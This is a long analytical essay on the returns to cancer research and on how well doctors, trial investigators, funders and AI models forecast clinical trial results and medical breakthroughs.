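The lowest estimate of the cost per year of life gained comes from SWOG, a network that runs publicly funded cancer trials. Its *14+ Million Years of Life* (2022) describes an analysis that credits four decades of trials with 14.2 million years of life, at $326 each. That figure counts only federal spending on the trials, not what companies spent developing the drugs or what patients and insurers paid for them.

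*Returns to Life Sciences Funding* (Karnofsky, 2014), an early attempt to compare research with bed nets, estimated that cancer research would save a year of life for about $2,800. Karnofsky compared the National Cancer Institute's budget with the expected fall in American cancer deaths and assumed that publicly funded research would cause half of that fall, a share he based on an adviser's opinion and a rough check against past progress. If the share were 25%, the cost would double to $5,600.

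Karnofsky called the estimate extremely rough. It omits private and foreign research spending and any increase in the cost of care, which makes research look cheaper than it is. It also omits patients outside the United States and the benefits of less illness, which makes research look more expensive than it is.

| Estimate | Costs included | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| SWOG | Federal spending on the network's trials | $326 |
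| Karnofsky | The NCI's budget | About $2,800 |
| Lichtenberg | New cancer drugs, without R&D | Under $3,000 |
| Sun and colleagues, R&D only | All cancer R&D since 1971 | About $14,000 |
| Sun and colleagues, R&D and care | The same, plus the extra cost of care | About $31,000 |

The last two figures come from dividing Sun and colleagues' costs by their estimate of 23 million years of life gained. If many of those years come from people whose cancers were harmless, the true cost per year gained is higher.

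By Karnofsky's estimates, bed nets cost about $80 per DALY, which made them 35 times as cost-effective as cancer research. But he thought well-chosen research could achieve much more per dollar than average and might be about as cost-effective as nets.

The estimates of past returns do not establish what the next dollar will achieve. Sun and colleagues write in a VoxEU summary that research may have paid off on average even if current spending is too high. Chandra and colleagues come closest to estimating a marginal return, but they infer it from past differences between cancers. Karnofsky found no study that estimated the future return on an additional dollar.

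### A $197 trillion prize

Other economists have estimated the value of success first, then worked out what chance of success would justify the spending. Econlib (2005) quotes Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel's estimate that permanently cutting American cancer deaths by 1% would be worth nearly $500 billion, and that a cure, "if one is feasible", would be worth about $50 trillion. Management-Issues' *War on cancer makes economic sense* reports Murphy's conclusion that another $100 billion of research would be worthwhile if it had a one in five chance of achieving the 1% cut.

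Philipson, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a much larger figure in *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer*. They assume that American cancer deaths fall steadily from 2030, reach zero by 2040 and stay there until at least 2064. This would add 339 million years of life. Valuing each of those years at $580,000, based on US government practice, gives a benefit of $197 trillion, or about $125 trillion in present value. ITIF's *Eliminating cancer deaths generate 186 trillion total economic benefits* (2026) describes a companion report by Stephen Moore and Tomas Philipson with a slightly lower total.

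The paper puts the cost of eliminating cancer deaths at $500 billion to $900 billion and assumes that the effort succeeds. A funder who doubts this can use the higher cost to work out how likely success would have to be:

*break-even chance = cost ÷ value of success = $0.9 trillion ÷ $125 trillion = about 0.7%*

The calculation that a 0.7% chance of success would justify the programme uses $0.9 trillion as the cost of one attempt, but Philipson and colleagues present it as the cost of success. Nobody knows what success would cost, so the low threshold alone doesn't make the programme an excellent bet. The funder also has to judge how likely it is that $0.9 trillion would be enough.

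Suppose two funders accept the $125 trillion benefit, but one thinks there is a 5% chance that $0.9 trillion is enough to achieve it and the other thinks the chance is 0.1%. If spending less than the full cost achieves nothing, the first expects about $7 of benefit per dollar and the second expects 14 cents. Nothing in the paper shows which of them is right.

Cotton-Barratt's formula doesn't settle the matter either, because its result depends on the assumed chance of success. If the world had already spent $1 trillion on cancer research (an invented figure) and had an even chance of eliminating cancer deaths by the time total spending reached 100 times that amount, the next $0.9 trillion would have a 7% chance of success. If the chance of success by then were only 5%, the next $0.9 trillion would have a 0.7% chance and would just break even.

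The paper's cost estimates do little to narrow this range. For one, Philipson and colleagues multiplied an earlier figure for the R&D spending needed to gain a year of life, about $2,475 in today's money, by the 339 million years they hoped to gain. This assumes that preventing the last cancer death will cost no more than past successes did on average. Their other benchmark is roughly two years of spending on all American medical research, which has no clear connection to the difficulty of eliminating cancer.

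Sun's study, which Philipson also co-wrote, implies a much higher R&D cost of about $14,000 per year of life. At that rate, eliminating cancer deaths would cost about $4.8 trillion, even before adjusting for inflation, and the research would break even at a 4% chance of success.

Several other assumptions make the programme look better:

- Deaths start to fall as soon as the spending starts, which produces an annual return of 570% to 1,024%. If the same fall began 15 years later, the return on a programme of about $840 billion would drop to roughly 25% a year. That is still high, but the original range mostly reflects the lack of any delay.
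- The baseline keeps death rates at their 2023 level until 2064. If they instead kept falling by 1.3% a year, about a quarter of the deaths would disappear without the programme.
- The cost covers R&D but not treatment. At an invented price of $100,000 for each death averted, treatment would add about $2.7 trillion.

The benefit is proportional to the fall in deaths, so the programme could repay its $0.9 trillion cost by cutting deaths by just 0.7%, if it did so on the same schedule. Spending that much over a decade would mean spending about 13 times the NCI's current budget each year, which the paper gives as a little over $7 billion. It would be surprising if that didn't reduce deaths by 0.7%. A funder who values a year of American life at $580,000 therefore has a good case for more cancer research, even without expecting it to eliminate the disease.

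The case is weaker for a funder who could buy bed nets instead. Even if success were certain, spending $0.9 trillion for 339 million years of life would cost about $2,650 per year of life gained. That is more than ten times the $246 per DALY that Constantin's figures imply for nets, though only a tiny part of such a budget could be spent on nets. Counting patients in other countries would narrow the gap, perhaps by a lot, because most people who die of cancer live outside the United States.

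### Using the record to judge another programme

The cancer programme is a fairer precedent than Apollo, because people study it for its size and cost rather than its success, but it is only one programme. A funder who starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would give the next programme a 50% chance of success. Counting the cancer programme as a success raises that estimate to 67%, and counting it as a failure lowers it to 33%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how the funder defines success, and a funder with any other relevant evidence should change it less.

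Treating each cancer as a separate programme gives more cases to judge by. For most of the cancers that Chandra and colleagues studied, the research was worth its cost, which is some evidence that decades of heavy spending on a disease usually achieve something worthwhile. The cases aren't independent, though, because a drug or a discovery about cell biology can help with several cancers.

Treatment averted 1% of expected deaths from lung cancer, 6% from colorectal cancer, 17% from prostate cancer and 28% from breast cancer. These are probably the most useful figures for a programme that aims to produce treatments. They are averages over decades, so they understate what treatment was achieving by 2020. They also vary widely, even though research on all four diseases had access to the same basic science. The total for deaths averted by any means would be a misleading guide for research on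 slowing ageing, because so much of it came from people smoking less, and ageing has no known cause that people can avoid so easily.

We can't tell from the record how much of this progress the National Cancer Act caused, because we can't observe what would have happened without it. Companies, charities and other countries would have gone on studying cancer anyway. The record also contains no example of the kind of success that the most ambitious programmes aim for. Goddard and colleagues found that prevention, screening and treatment together averted fewer than half of the expected deaths from each of the five cancers. The history of cancer research therefore offers no base rate for a treatment that delays most diseases of old age by ten years, so a funder who hopes for one needs evidence about that particular treatment.

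## Whether anyone can tell in advance which treatments will work

To judge a particular treatment's chances, a funder can ask specialists, the people running its trials or, more recently, an AI model. If any of them can predict which treatments will work, a funder who uses their predictions should do better than one who relies on the base rate. Researchers have tested this by collecting forecasts before clinical trials report and comparing them with the results.

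### How to score a forecast

A single forecast is hard to judge, because a treatment with a 30% chance of success will sometimes succeed. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, mostly with two measures.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier introduced it in 1950 to check weather forecasts, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*.

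AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Treatment | Forecast | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Works | 0.04 |
| B | 60% | Fails | 0.36 |
| C | 30% | Works | 0.49 |
| D | 10% | Fails | 0.01 |

The squared gaps average 0.225, which is the Brier score. Of the four possible pairs of one success and one failure, the forecaster ranked three correctly (A above B, A above D and C above D) and one wrongly (C below B), so the AUC is 0.75.

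If the forecaster had halved all four probabilities, the ranking would be the same and the AUC would still be 0.75, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.29 because it also depends on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Someone who believes a treatment has a 70% chance of success can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, but a worse 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will succeed. A score means little without a comparison, though. On BIO's figures, 7.9% of candidates entering Phase I win approval, so anyone who forecasts 7.9% for every candidate will score about 0.07 without knowing anything about the drugs.

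### What doctors and investigators predicted

Much of the evidence on human forecasters comes from Jonathan Kimmelman's research group at McGill University. In one study, the group asked 137 oncologists who specialised in lung, colorectal or genitourinary cancer to forecast five current randomised trials in their own specialty. It asked them for the probability that each trial would succeed on its primary outcome, the main result it was designed to measure.

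| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Random probabilities | 0.33 |
| Individual oncologists, on average | 0.29 |
| The oncologists' forecasts combined | 0.25 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| An algorithm using base rates | 0.19 |

The oncologists knew roughly how often trials succeed. Their average forecast was 34%, and 40% of the trials were positive. But they couldn't tell which trials would succeed. Their AUC was 0.52 individually and 0.43 when the researchers combined their forecasts.

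Combining forecasts can improve the Brier score even if nobody has any skill, because it cancels out extreme answers. If one oncologist says 90% and another says 10%, their scores average 0.41 whatever happens, while the average of their forecasts, 50%, scores 0.25. The algorithm scored best, and it used no expert opinion about the drugs. It must have used different base rates for different trials, because it scored below 0.24, the best score possible from giving every trial the same forecast when 40% are positive.

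In The ASCO Post interview *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*, Kimmelman said better incentives for accuracy might have changed the result. He added that the group was writing up another study in which oncologists had shown "surprisingly high skill".

*The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023) probably describes that experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma to receive a short training module or not. The training group forecast five recently completed trials and then learned how accurate their forecasts had been. Both groups then forecast trials that were still running, 25 in all.

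The training made no clear difference. The Brier score was 0.21 with training and 0.22 without, and the AUC was 0.73 with training and 0.70 without. But both groups did significantly better than always guessing 50%.

Nobody has shown why these specialists did better than the 137 oncologists. They may know more about how treatments for their cancers work, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. If each specialty in the earlier study had its own five trials, there were only 15 trials, few enough that an AUC of 0.43 is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.7. Asking more oncologists about the same trials would hardly narrow that range.

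Doing better than a constant forecast of 50% is also weak evidence of skill. If a third of the 25 trials were positive, someone who forecast 33% every time would have scored 0.22 too. The AUC is better evidence, because giving the same forecast every time always produces an AUC of 0.5.

In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) surveyed the scientists in charge of trials, who might be expected to know more about their own treatments than other specialists do. They emailed the investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials to ask how likely each trial was to get a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment, to recruit all its patients and to finish on time. They got 740 replies.

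| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Brier score from the base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result (104 trials) | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment (281 trials) | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Finishing on time (536 trials) | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three, especially timing. Their forecasts of results had an AUC of 0.76, the highest in any of these studies, so they could rank trials fairly well. But the probabilities they gave were too high, and their Brier score was no better than if they had given every trial a 50% chance.

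That kind of error is easy to correct. Subtracting 16 percentage points from every forecast of a significant result would have improved the Brier score to about 0.22. A funder could therefore ask investigators for a probability and subtract the usual overestimate. The right amount to subtract is uncertain, because the estimate comes from 104 trials and only a sixth of the investigators replied to the survey.

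*Predicting clinical trial results* (Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin, 2023) reviews five such studies. It concludes that individual experts often have little to offer, but that forecasts, especially combined ones, often contain a "signal" about which trials will be positive.

These tests probably understate what experts know. Expert committees had generally reviewed the evidence before anyone launched the trials, so most ideas that experts thought hopeless never reached a trial. Trial ethics also requires real uncertainty among experts about whether the new treatment is better than standard care. Doctors who can't rank the treatments that remain may still be good at rejecting bad ideas earlier.

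### Testing AI models on unpublished results

AI models are harder to test on past trials, because the results may have been in their training data. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest meant to solve this problem. Entrants submit forecasts before a three-month window opens, and the organisers score only forecasts for trials whose first results appear during the window. The first live round was due to take entries until 31 May 2026.

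Wang and colleagues also built two test sets, Winter 2025 and Summer 2025, from earlier trials. They used automated web searches to remove any trial whose results had appeared online before the cutoff date, including in blogs and financial statements. A researcher then spent two to four hours checking each of 50 trials by hand. The only doubtful case involved a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

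The Summer 2025 set has 857 questions about 240 trials. Most ask whether a treatment was significantly better than its comparator, such as a placebo. Others ask whether the trial met a particular endpoint, meaning that it found a significant positive result on something it was designed to measure. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of "yes" cases and the share of "no" cases that a system gets right, so guessing scores 50%.

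| System | Did the treatment beat its comparator? | Did the trial meet the endpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, shown similar past trials | 74% | 63% |
| o3-mini, searching the web | 74% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 58% |
| Simple neural network | 68% | 68% |
| Random forest | 62% | 66% |

The last two are older statistical methods, which Wang and colleagues trained on thousands of past trials using facts such as phase and enrolment. These methods beat every language model on endpoint questions.

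If a system correctly identifies 74% of successes and 74% of failures, and 40% of treatments succeed, then 65% of the treatments it picks will succeed. If only 10% of treatments succeed, 24% of its picks will. Both are large improvements on the base rates. However, each trial supplies three or four questions on average, so these scores aren't directly comparable with forecasts of a trial's main result.

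The scores also vary a lot between test sets. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% on endpoint questions in Winter 2025 and 58% in Summer 2025. Wang and colleagues suspect that it did well in winter partly because its training data extended past that set's cutoff date. But GPT-5, which they do not flag for this problem, had almost as large a gap, scoring 78% in winter and 58% in summer. Having seen the results in training therefore can't explain most of the gap. The winter set had only about 80 endpoint questions, so luck may have played a large part.

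Web search sometimes turned up unexpected evidence. In one case, o3-mini found a patient's blog about taking part in a similar trial. The searches cost more than $1,000 in total and helped in summer but not in winter. Wang and colleagues tested no models newer than November 2025, so these results probably understate what current AI can do.

A Danish start-up, BioinvestGPT, has forecast the results of real trials by simulating them with virtual patients. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, in July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials, and by October it had been right about five out of six. It correctly predicted that del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a type of muscular dystrophy, would miss its goal. Novartis shares fell by 11%, so investors had evidently expected the drug to succeed. The company's record is promising, but someone tossing a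 coin would get at least five out of six right 11% of the time.

### Leaks and memories

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, tested how well four newer models could predict whether Phase III cancer trials would finish or stop early. On 675 past trials, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an AUC of 0.92, far above any human result described here. Fezzi then looked for ways the answers could already have been available to the models.

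The number of patients listed for a trial can reveal that it stopped early, because the public registry replaces planned enrolment with actual enrolment when a trial ends. A trial that planned for 400 patients and stopped halfway might be listed with 200. The typical completed trial had enrolled 102% of its target, and the typical stopped trial 47%. Ranking the trials by that percentage alone gave an AUC of 0.76, while planned enrolment was useless.

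A gradient-boosted tree, a type of statistical model, relied almost entirely on this leak. The language models relied on it much less because they also recognised the trials. Fezzi removed each trial's title, registry number and enrolment, and asked the models to identify the trial from the rest of the design. Claude gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials, and the other three models did so for 43% to 63%. Claude predicted outcomes almost as well from the title and registry number alone as it did from the design.

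The fairer test uses trials that the registry first listed as finished or stopped after 1 December 2025, the training cutoff of GPT-5.5. Of these 136 trials, 35 had stopped.

| Model | AUC, past trials, enrolment shown | AUC, past trials, enrolment hidden | AUC, trials ending after 1 December 2025, enrolment hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
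| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Gradient-boosted tree | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The fall from 0.90 to 0.72 could mean that Claude had been recalling results from its training data, or that the later trials were harder to forecast. Claude's training data run to June 2026, so they could have covered 93 of the 136 trials. But its lead over GPT-5.5 on those 93 was only 0.01, compared with 0.24 on the other 43, which neither model's training data could have covered. If memory explained Claude's advantage, its lead should have been larger on the 93. However, only nine of the 43 trials had stopped, so much of the larger lead may be luck.

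*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) found less sign of memory in a different task, ranking possible targets for new drugs. The models' average AUC was almost the same before and after their training cutoffs. For the larger of two Llama models, it fell from 0.75 to 0.74.

A perfect score on Fezzi's test wouldn't show that a model can identify effective treatments. Lack of efficacy was the stated reason for stopping only 15.7% of the 434 stopped trials in the full data set. Recruitment problems accounted for 28%, and business, funding or administrative reasons for 17%. A trial can also finish and show that the drug doesn't work. A model like this might help a funder judge whether M72's trial would finish, but not whether the vaccine protects people.

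The leak may also affect CT Open. The simple methods that did best on endpoint questions used enrolment figures, which could have revealed some of the answers if they were final rather than planned.

### Funders' forecasts about their own grants

Two of the funders discussed earlier have scored their own predictions. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants of all kinds. They had scored 743 of these as true or false, and about half of those 743 had come true.

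The staff's forecasts had an overall Brier score of 0.217. Compared with always saying 50%, their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones improved the score by 0.037, and poor calibration worsened it by about 0.004. The forecasts were well calibrated but not very informative. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspects that this is because staff made most of them in seconds or minutes. Untrained participants in the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21 in their first year, though on different questions.

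Staff seemed overconfident when they were more than 90% sure, since only slightly more than half of those predictions came true, but there were just eight such predictions. A more serious weakness of this evidence is that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 forecasts with known outcomes, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. GiveWell's forecasts were slightly too low for unlikely events and slightly too high for likely ones. For example, events it had given a 10–20% chance happened 25% of the time. GiveWell also found that its staff and the organisations it funds were often too optimistic about timelines, as the principal investigators were.

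These records provide little evidence about whether funders can pick successful research. Many of the published examples concern what a grantee will do, such as hiring analysts or opening offices in more countries. In an example closer to medical research, Open Philanthropy gave a 20% chance that someone would run a trial by July 2022 in which researchers deliberately infected volunteers to test a COVID-19 vaccine. That forecast was still about whether a trial would happen, not whether a vaccine would work.

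Forecasts about benefits can be harder to settle. In 2022 GiveWell forecast a 60% chance that its cost-effectiveness estimate for a water chlorination programme would reach a certain level by April 2023. When April came, GiveWell didn't have enough new data to update the estimate, so it couldn't score the forecast.

Forecasts about research also have to cover longer periods than most of these did. Only 13% of Open Philanthropy's predictions were for four or more years ahead. They were about as accurate as the shorter-term ones, but staff chose what to predict and may have avoided the hardest long-term questions.

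### What modest skill is worth

Even a forecaster with an AUC of about 0.7 can be valuable to someone with many candidates to choose from. Suppose 28.9% of a developer's candidates would pass Phase II, which is BIO's average, but the developer can afford to test only a fifth of them. The next table shows what happens if it picks the fifth that the forecaster ranks highest.

The example assumes that the forecaster's ratings form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for treatments that will succeed and one for treatments that will fail. It uses the same costs and later pass rates as the earlier stage-by-stage example.

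| Forecaster's AUC | Share of chosen candidates that pass Phase II | Cost per approval, from Phase II onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 29% | $560 million |
| 0.60 | 40% | $480 million |
| 0.70 | 52% | $440 million |
| 0.76 | 60% | $420 million |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 100% | $370 million |

Forecasts with an AUC of 0.70 give the developer well over half of the saving that perfect foresight about Phase II would bring. Even perfect foresight would save only about a third of the cost, because many of the chosen candidates would still fail in Phase III. Forecasts cost little to collect compared with the $40 million cost of a mistaken Phase II trial in this example. Benjamin and colleagues designed their survey to take no more than five minutes.

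The Brier score hardly reflects this benefit. A forecaster who gave every candidate a 28.9% chance would score 0.21, and a well-calibrated forecaster with an AUC of 0.70 would score only slightly better, at about 0.18. Yet using the second forecaster to choose candidates nearly doubles the pass rate among those chosen.

Forecasting skill helps less when the developer can afford to test a larger share of its candidates. If it could test half of them, the same forecaster would raise the pass rate to only 41%. These estimates also depend on the specialists' AUC of 0.70 carrying over to Phase II. It might not, because they were forecasting randomised cancer trials, and experts may know less about drugs at an earlier stage.

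A funder also has to consider how much good each treatment would do. A well-calibrated forecaster with an AUC of 0.70 would give most of these candidates a chance of success between about 12% and 50%, a range of roughly four to one. If one treatment would help ten times as many people as another, that would usually outweigh the difference in their forecast chances.

A funder with only one candidate to consider, as with M72's Phase III trial, needs a probability that is about right, because ranking doesn't help. Suppose the investigators say 60% and the true chance is 43%. A drug developer would usually make the same decision with either number, since in the earlier example Phase III was worth running if the chance of approval was above about 11%. But a charity that used the 60% to compare the trial with bed nets would overestimate the trial's cost-effectiveness by almost 40%.

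## How far treatments that do not yet exist can be forecast to get

Trial forecasts concern treatments that someone has already made. A funder who hopes for a drug that slows ageing has to forecast a discovery, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can do this in detail. He reasoned that history depends heavily on what people come to know, and that no scientific method can predict today what they will only learn tomorrow. A chemist who could write down the structure of a drug that delays ageing by ten years, and explain why it works, would already have invented it.

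Popper's argument seems sound, but it only rules out predicting what a discovery will be. It does not rule out predicting how often discoveries will come or how large they will be. American drug approvals come at a fairly steady pace, so a forecaster can estimate how many there will be in the next decade without identifying the drugs. Popper accepted that some predictions about society were possible. A funder needs to know whether a past rate or a known limit applies to the treatment they have in mind.

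### The largest effect the next 50 years might bring

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2025), in *There is no upper limit on the maximum effect*, estimated a rate and looked for a limit in cancer treatment. They used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. Their data came from 716 randomised trials, run between 1955 and 2018, that compared 984 new treatments with standard ones in almost 350,000 patients. They took the trials from funders' and registries' lists, and included unpublished ones, so that failures would count too.

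Each effect is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a good outcome with the new treatment divided by the odds with the standard one. The odds are the chance that a good outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The table shows how many patients would do well on a new treatment.

| Odds ratio | If 5% do well on standard treatment | If 20% do | If 50% do |
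|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| 23 | 55% | 85% | 96% |
| 50 | 72% | 93% | 98% |
| 1,008 | 98% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The method has three steps.

1. The analyst picks a high threshold and keeps only the effects above it. According to *How far can you go?*, which recommends the same theory for predicting how far enzymes can improve, the threshold is often around the 90th to 95th percentile.
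2. The analyst fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which those effects exceed the threshold. The share of them that exceed it by more than x is (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ), where σ sets the scale and γ the shape.
3. The analyst extends the curve beyond the largest effect seen so far, and uses the expected number of future trials to estimate the next record.

The forecast depends almost entirely on γ. *Human mortality at extreme age*, which fits the same curve to people who live past 105, explains that a negative γ implies a finite limit, at σ divided by −γ above the threshold, while a γ of zero or more implies none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is an odds ratio of 3 and σ is 2. If γ is −0.1, no treatment can have an odds ratio above 23. If γ is 0, about one in 22,000 of the effects above the threshold will exceed 23, and if γ is 0.5, one in 36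 will.

For cancer trials, γ was positive, so the data showed no upper limit. The researchers' conference summary, *Estimation of an Upper Limit on the Maximum Effect*, predicts that the largest odds ratio of the next 50 years will be 23, with a 95% interval from 4 to 43. It also gives a 20% chance that some treatment will have an odds ratio above 50. That is a higher chance than the interval would seem to allow, probably because the interval describes the uncertainty about a typical record, while the actual record could be far from typical.

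Djulbegovic and colleagues also estimate that running 40 or 60 trials a year, instead of about 20, would double or triple the chance of finding a dramatic effect. If the trials are independent, the chance of an odds ratio above 50 would rise from 20% to 36% or 49%. This is one of the few estimates of what more research would bring, but the baseline of 20 trials a year is doubtful. The 716 trials over 63 years average about 11 a year, and at that pace the chance would be only about 12%.

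The largest past effect was an odds ratio of 45, but its 95% interval ran from 2 to 1,008. If 5% of patients do well on standard treatment, that interval means anywhere from 10% to 98% would do well on the new one. Effects this large usually shrink when later trials are added. Medical Xpress (2012) describes a study of about 85,000 treatment comparisons, in which very large effects came mostly from small trials. In the typical first trial with such an effect, only 18 patients had the outcome the researchers were counting. When the researchers added later trials, the median odds ratio for these treatments fell from about 12 to 4. John Ioannidis, who worked on both studies, says in Stanford Medicine's *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong, researcher says* (2012) that almost any new study claiming a very large effect is followed by one that finds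 otherwise. A curve fitted to reported effects may therefore partly reflect chance results in small trials, which would make future breakthroughs look likelier than they are.

Odds ratios have no upper limit, but a large one can reflect a small benefit. A treatment that cures everyone has an infinite odds ratio, and raising a cure rate from 99% to 99.9% gives an odds ratio of about 10 while helping fewer than one patient in a hundred. The ratio also doesn't show how long a benefit lasts.

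According to the summary, the forecast holds only "if effect patterns remain the same". That assumption is reasonable for cancer drugs, which have six decades of trials to support it, but it would fail if a new technology changed how researchers find treatments. For ageing, there is no such series of trials to extrapolate from.

### A vaccine that never came and one that came early

On 23 April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. In the text of her statement, which the health official McGinnis (1984) sent to colleagues, she said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years and a blood test widely available in about six months. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), an official note from the same day, predicted more confidently that the discovery would lead to an effective vaccine.

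Heckler spoke only of testing a vaccine within two years, though people often remember this as a promise of the vaccine itself. She was nearly right, as the first American trial in people began in 1987, about a year late. The blood test took ten months. Only the note's prediction of an effective vaccine failed. The best result so far came from Thailand in 2009, where a vaccine appeared to cut infections by 31%, but a similar vaccine didn't work in South Africa. De Miguel concludes in *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time* that no HIV vaccine has yet shown protection in large trials. Gray (2026) expects the next large test of whether one works to be at least five years away, which would be at least 47 years after Heckler's announcement.

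Gray also points out that researchers have since found other, highly effective ways to prevent infection. A funder in 1984 would have been right to give a high chance to some medical means of prevention, but not to a vaccine specifically. When nobody knows which approach will work, it is safer to forecast the benefit than the particular treatment that will provide it.

Experts made the opposite mistake about COVID-19 vaccines and were too pessimistic. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 specialists, who had a median of 25 years' experience with vaccines, in June and early July 2020. They seemed to think the public might get a vaccine in the summer of 2021 at the earliest, and possibly not until 2022. Carnegie Mellon University summarised their view as no vaccine for the general public before the autumn of 2021. The specialists'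 median estimate was a 40% chance that the first large North American trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked. The first two large trials both reported efficacy of about 95% in November 2020, and every American adult was eligible for a vaccine by April 2021.

In *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu collected scorable forecasts from ten experts and eleven people from the top 1% of forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website. Each month they averaged the group's probabilities.

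| Month of the forecast | What the group was forecasting | Median date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Approval in the US or EU | May 2021 | 5 months late |
| July 2020 | Approval in the US or EU | April 2021 | 4 months late |
| August 2020 | Emergency approval in the US | February 2021 | 2 months late |
| September 2020 | Emergency approval in the US | January 2021 | 1 month late |

The group did worse at predicting how well a vaccine would work. In June it gave only a 12% chance that any vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy by 10 December. In August it expected a vaccine with emergency approval to be 50% effective, but the first one was 95%. It also underestimated treatments. It gave only a 6% chance that a survival benefit would be shown by July, but the steroid dexamethasone had shown one by then.

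These errors are smaller than they look. In June the group's 80% range for the approval date ran from November 2020 to August 2022, which included the true date. Events with a 12% chance also happen sometimes. McAndrew and colleagues could score only six of their 26 questions. The averaged forecast beat most individuals on five of those six, but six questions are too few to show whether experts or practised forecasters did better.

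Dattani (2020) suspects that forecasters relied too much on how long vaccines normally take, and on experts who were trying to manage expectations. The normal record was discouraging. Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Probability of Success and Timelines for the Development of Vaccines* describes an analysis of 220 attempts to develop vaccines for emerging viral diseases, which found a 10% chance of getting from Phase II to a licence within ten years. Most of the successes were against pandemic influenza, and 2 Minute Medicine's *Success rates and timelines of recently studied viral vaccine candidates* reports that without them the chance was one in 30. Yet *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs* puts the success rate of company-sponsored vaccine programmes at 39.6%, with approvals concentrated in 12 of 27 disease categories.

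The success of the COVID-19 vaccine programme was less surprising than its speed. Past success rates were still somewhat useful in 2020. If 20 candidates were in trials and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was 49% at the lowest of these rates, 88% at the middle one and almost 100% at the highest. By October 2020, the Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (2020) rated the chances of a safe and effective vaccine as high. Past timelines were not useful, because much of the usual delay comes from companies finishing one stage before they risk money on the next. For COVID-19, governments paid for trials and factories in advance, and the virus was so common that the trials produced results quickly.

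### What reviews of long-range forecasts found

Two vaccines are too few to show how accurate such forecasts usually are. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely to arrive by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half had arrived on time. Accuracy varied widely between fields, and forecasts about computers and communications did best. Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how overconfident they were. They were badly overconfident if "very likely" meant 80%, but not if it meant a little better than even.

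Fye (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of past forecasts and found that only the method and the length of time forecast clearly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a longer account of the same project, written for the US defence department in 2012. Extending a measured trend predicted timing better than opinion did. Similarly, the past rate of decline in American cancer deaths predicted later deaths better than any of the official targets did.

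Funders can't easily apply this lesson to a new kind of treatment. A forecaster can extend the trend in the cancer death rate, or in the number of drugs approved each year, but a drug that nobody has designed has no trend to extend. Long-range forecasts about such drugs therefore rely mostly on opinion, the less accurate method.

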